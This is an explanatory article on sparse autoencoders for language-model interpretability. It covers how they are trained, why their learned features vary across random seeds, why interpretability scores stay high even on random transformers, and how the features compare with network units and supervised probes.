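An autoencoder's input is the activation pattern h of one layer, which in a language model means the pattern for one token.

1. The encoder multiplies h by a matrix of weights, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. The result is a list z that is much longer than h. For a layer of 768 units, it might have 16,384 entries.
2. Each entry has its own direction in the layer's space. The decoder multiplies every direction by the value of its entry and adds them up to get a reconstruction, ĥ.
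3. Training adjusts both sets of weights so that ĥ is close to h while few entries are active at once. The original network doesn't change.

In symbols,

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

and Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss as the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|z_i|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the sum of the entries, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Designers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the entries and lengthening the directions. A popular variant called TopK has no penalty and instead sets all but the k largest entries to zero. Researchers call the set of directions the autoencoder's dictionary, and they call each entry together with its direction a feature.

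### Why sparsity can pick out directions

The triangle of features from the toy model of superposition shows what the penalty adds. Suppose that only one of the features A, B and C is present at a time, and that the autoencoder's three directions are 120 degrees apart, like the features. The autoencoder can reconstruct all three patterns perfectly however we rotate its directions together.

| Turn of the three directions | Entries needed to reconstruct A | Sum of the entries |
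|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 30 degrees | 1.15 and 0.58 | 1.73 |
| 60 degrees | 1 and 1 | 2 |

The reconstruction error is zero in every row, so reconstruction alone allows the directions to be rotated as freely as in a linear network. The penalty is lowest when the directions line up with the features.

Sparsity doesn't always make a pattern's code unique. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains a classical condition based on a dictionary's "spark", the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2m, no pattern has two different codes with m or fewer active entries. The triangle's spark is 3, which guarantees a unique code with one active entry but not with two. If entries can be negative, A + B gives the same pattern as −C. Calculating the spark of a large dictionary is infeasible. *Toward Identifiable Sparse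 Autoencoders* (2026) adds that whether autoencoders learn dictionaries that meet such conditions is poorly understood, and that their simple encoders may be unable to find the sparsest codes even if they do.

Korznikov and colleagues tested recovery on artificial data with known features. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and combined about 20 of them to make each pattern. When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active entries per batch instead of per pattern, accounted for about two-thirds of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features, so BatchTopK's failure must come from how it trains. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK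 recovered 43% and the three other designs recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them common features.

### Changing only the autoencoder's seed

We can test learned features by checking whether two autoencoders find the same ones, since nobody has a list of a real network's features to compare them with. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

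Autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared 42% of their 32,768 features for a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% of about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B. This is far more than chance, since the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given feature in a layer of 768 units would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with it. But most features had no counterpart. Even with nine seeds for the Pythia layer, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others.

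The unmatched features could look sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its partner under the other seed responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10.

Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap in features between seeds fell with more features or more active entries, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, autoencoders with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. This helps explain why earlier work, which used smaller autoencoders with such a penalty, had found more agreement between seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for instance, tried two seeds and reported that its training runs were robust to the choice of seed.

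The most detailed figures by design come from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features on a layer of GPT-2's residual stream, and also compared other designs. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a direction with a cosine of 0.7 or more to it, and unstable if at most 5% did. (JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.)

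| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The most stable design was the least accurate at reconstruction. But JumpReLU was more stable than TopK at the same accuracy, so instability doesn't result only from accurate reconstruction. On average, a feature in the main TopK experiment reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, compared with 42% for Pythia. These figures aren't directly comparable because the TopK experiment used dictionaries half the size and matched features only by their decoder directions, and the models and layers differed.

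A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of 45 degrees, so some matches could be false. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this on a 512-unit layer of Pythia-70M. The activity of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so the matches were mostly genuine. The share of features that recurred under both other seeds was 64% with 64 active features per token, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. With 256, nearly 80% of the features were almost never active, but even among the rest only about 16% recurred. A code with 256 active features for 512 dimensions is barely sparse, so training probably doesn't strongly favor one set of directions.

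### What recurs, and attempts to make more of it recur

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often. The unstable features also responded more to surface details. Their descriptions mentioned substrings in 38.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

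As a group, unstable features occupy much the same part of the activation space in every run, even though their individual directions differ, so they aren't just noise. To show how this can happen, the researchers created artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter. Twenty directions in one plane are 18 degrees apart on average, so many sets of directions describe the activity there about equally well.

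In that case the directions can again be rotated freely, but only within part of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable feature. The shared region in GPT-2 also has many more dimensions than a plane. By their measure, the unstable features spread over 59% to 65% as many dimensions as the layer has, compared with about 80% for the stable ones.

*Position* (2025) argues that researchers should make consistency a priority and measure it by the average similarity of matched features across runs. Several groups have tried to improve it:

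- Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and started a new autoencoder from those most likely to recur. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features.
- *Enforcing Orderedness* gives the features a fixed order, so that the first few must already reconstruct the pattern as well as possible.
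- Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced the encoder with a separate search for the sparse code of each pattern. Across four vision and language settings, the consistency of the directions was 17.6% higher than the average of six ordinary designs.
- Lim and colleagues looked for signs of stability in a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, six cheap statistics ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The best single sign was having close neighbours in the same dictionary, although the researchers had expected isolated features to recur more.

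Finding the same directions on every run doesn't show that they are the right ones. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, is consistent in this way. But *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that, in a model trained on neutrino data, one principal component combined two properties that an autoencoder kept separate.

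### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Researchers often judge an autoencoder by how well descriptions of its features predict their activity. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high score requires a trained network. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and copies of these models with random weights:

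1. They trained a TopK autoencoder on the activations of each network, layer by layer.
2. They picked 100 features per autoencoder, and a language model described each one from text that activated it.
3. The language model then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages really activated the feature.

The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest. A control that gave every token fresh random numbers each time it occurred scored near chance.

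The control suggests that the high scores come from similarities among the inputs. A random transformer has learned nothing about owls, but the word "owl" still produces similar patterns whenever it appears, just as similar pictures do in a random ReLU layer. A feature that is active on "owl" can score highly because it is easy to describe and its activity is easy to predict.

Heap and colleagues found that features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few, and they don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks. The description scores did not reflect this difference. Gerasimov and colleagues made the same comparison with GPT-2 and found that recurrence across seeds did differ, with a far smaller share of stable features in the random network. A good description is therefore weak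 evidence of learned computation unless its score is clearly higher than a random network's.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. On a layer of Gemma 2 2B, they report that their restricted autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and on finding single features that predict a concept (0.69 against 0.72). The closest match came from the mildest restriction, which kept each direction within 37 degrees of its random starting point.

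However, 37 degrees is a lot of freedom in a layer of 2,304 units. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, but a direction that moves 37 degrees towards a feature can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with it. Completely frozen directions, a stricter baseline, did clearly worse at reconstruction. The results show that the usual scores are too easy to achieve, but not that training the directions is pointless.

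### Three sources of variation

Two autoencoders may learn different directions because they differ in seed, size or sparsity, or because they were trained on networks with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose held the network fixed, so the differences they found come from the method and don't show that the network's own representations are ambiguous.

Changing an autoencoder's size changes which features it finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that small autoencoders miss some features that larger ones have. They also trained another autoencoder on a large autoencoder's directions, and many of these directions were combinations of features from a smaller one. Neither size gives a complete list of indivisible features, so Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size to suit the task. In a larger autoencoder,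 a general feature can also stop responding to some of the inputs it would be expected to cover. Paulo and Belrose cite work in which a feature for words beginning with L may fail to respond to "lion" because a more specific feature covers that word.

To match features between networks trained from different seeds, we have to compare when the features are active on the same inputs, or align the two layers first. Otherwise we can miss a match. The cat's directions in the invented networks A and B have a cosine of only 0.6, so the usual threshold of 0.7 would count them as different features.

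We can separate the effects of the network's seed and the autoencoder's seed by training several autoencoders on each of several networks. If features match as well between networks as between two autoencoders for one network, the network's seed adds no detectable variation. *PhysSAE* (2026) uses a design like this for networks that solve equations from physics. Autoencoders trained on the same network learned quite different features, with a mean cosine of about 0.35 between matched features. But a measure of how localised the causal effects were was stable across network seeds, so some conclusions can hold even when the individual features differ.

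### Whether there are discrete features to find

All these methods assume that activity divides into separate features. A network might instead represent some things continuously. Suppose a layer places hues around a circle, with similar hues close together. An autoencoder with six directions for hue could put them 60 degrees apart, but the same six directions turned by 20 degrees would describe the hues equally well. Each training run might produce a plausible "orange" feature, even though the network would contain no boundary between orange and yellow.

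Gerasimov and colleagues cite a recent argument that concepts with several dimensions allow several valid dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard an autoencoder's features as one useful way of dividing the activation space, not as a universal list.

The main reply comes from interventions. In a test used by Korznikov and colleagues, a language model correctly places Paris in France and gives its language as French. They trained a mask to select some of the autoencoder's features, then replaced those features' values for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give its language as French. Fully trained autoencoders scored about 0.72 on this test, which averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving the rest unchanged. Such specific effects would be surprising if features were only a convenient description.

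But the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73, and even those with completely frozen random directions scored around 0.6. The mask can select many features at once, and a combination of arbitrary directions can add up to the change the network responds to. A successful edit therefore shows that the layer holds country and language in a form that lets each be changed separately, but not that either is a single feature or that the autoencoder's directions are the network's own parts.

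*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives more specific evidence. A transcoder is much like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 units in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched these units, and removing the features' contributions reduced the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing less closely matched features had no strong effect.

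They also examined features for a token's character position within a line, which is a continuous quantity like hue. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest features followed the response of a single unit. In cases like this, the divisions seem to come from the network rather than the dictionary. But they are divisions between units, which autoencoders were supposed to replace.

### Learned features, units and probes compared

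Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders of different sizes on a layer of Gemma 3 4B, using two seeds per size. They counted a feature as matching a unit if both its incoming and its outgoing weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the unit's.

| Features in the transcoder | Recur under the other seed | Recur and match a unit |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
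| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Most features that recur across the two runs match single units in the network, except at the largest transcoder size. The network's units are the same in both runs, so both transcoders can find them. The number of recurring features slightly more than doubled when the total number of features increased about thirtyfold.

This result can't explain all recurrence, because about half of the TopK features that Gerasimov and colleagues studied were stable in GPT-2's residual stream, where the architecture doesn't favour the units' own directions.

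Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared transcoder features with the units themselves, keeping only each layer's most active units and treating positive and negative activity separately:

- **Interpretability:** At their strongest activations, units were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. Across their whole range of activity they were noticeably harder.
- **Predicting a labelled property:** Units did as well as transcoder features or better in all eight models tested.
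- **Specific two-word phrases:** The chosen transcoder feature's strongest example contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases. For units the figure was close to zero, although the chosen units still separated text with the phrase from other text almost perfectly.
- **Replacing the layer:** After a small trained correction, the most active units preserved the model's predictions better than a transcoder did, but reconstructed the layer's output less accurately.

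The case for learned features is therefore strongest for narrow, rare properties that have no dedicated unit. These comparisons used automated scores, so they don't show which method would help a person more.

Supervised probes usually do better than autoencoder features when the property is known in advance. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial data with known features and scored each method by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found. Linear probes for the most common features averaged 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. In a neutrino model, a probe predicted errors in the reconstructed angle well, but no single autoencoder feature passed the tests for that property.

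Results on real text depend on what information the probe can use. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a study in which autoencoder features that combined information from many tokens seemed to have an advantage. The advantage shrank when the probe could also use many tokens.

Training a probe requires labelled examples, so we can only probe for properties that someone has already thought of. An autoencoder can suggest properties that nobody has labelled. We can then check whether a suggested feature recurs under other seeds, collect labelled examples of the property, and train a probe for it with the usual random-label control.
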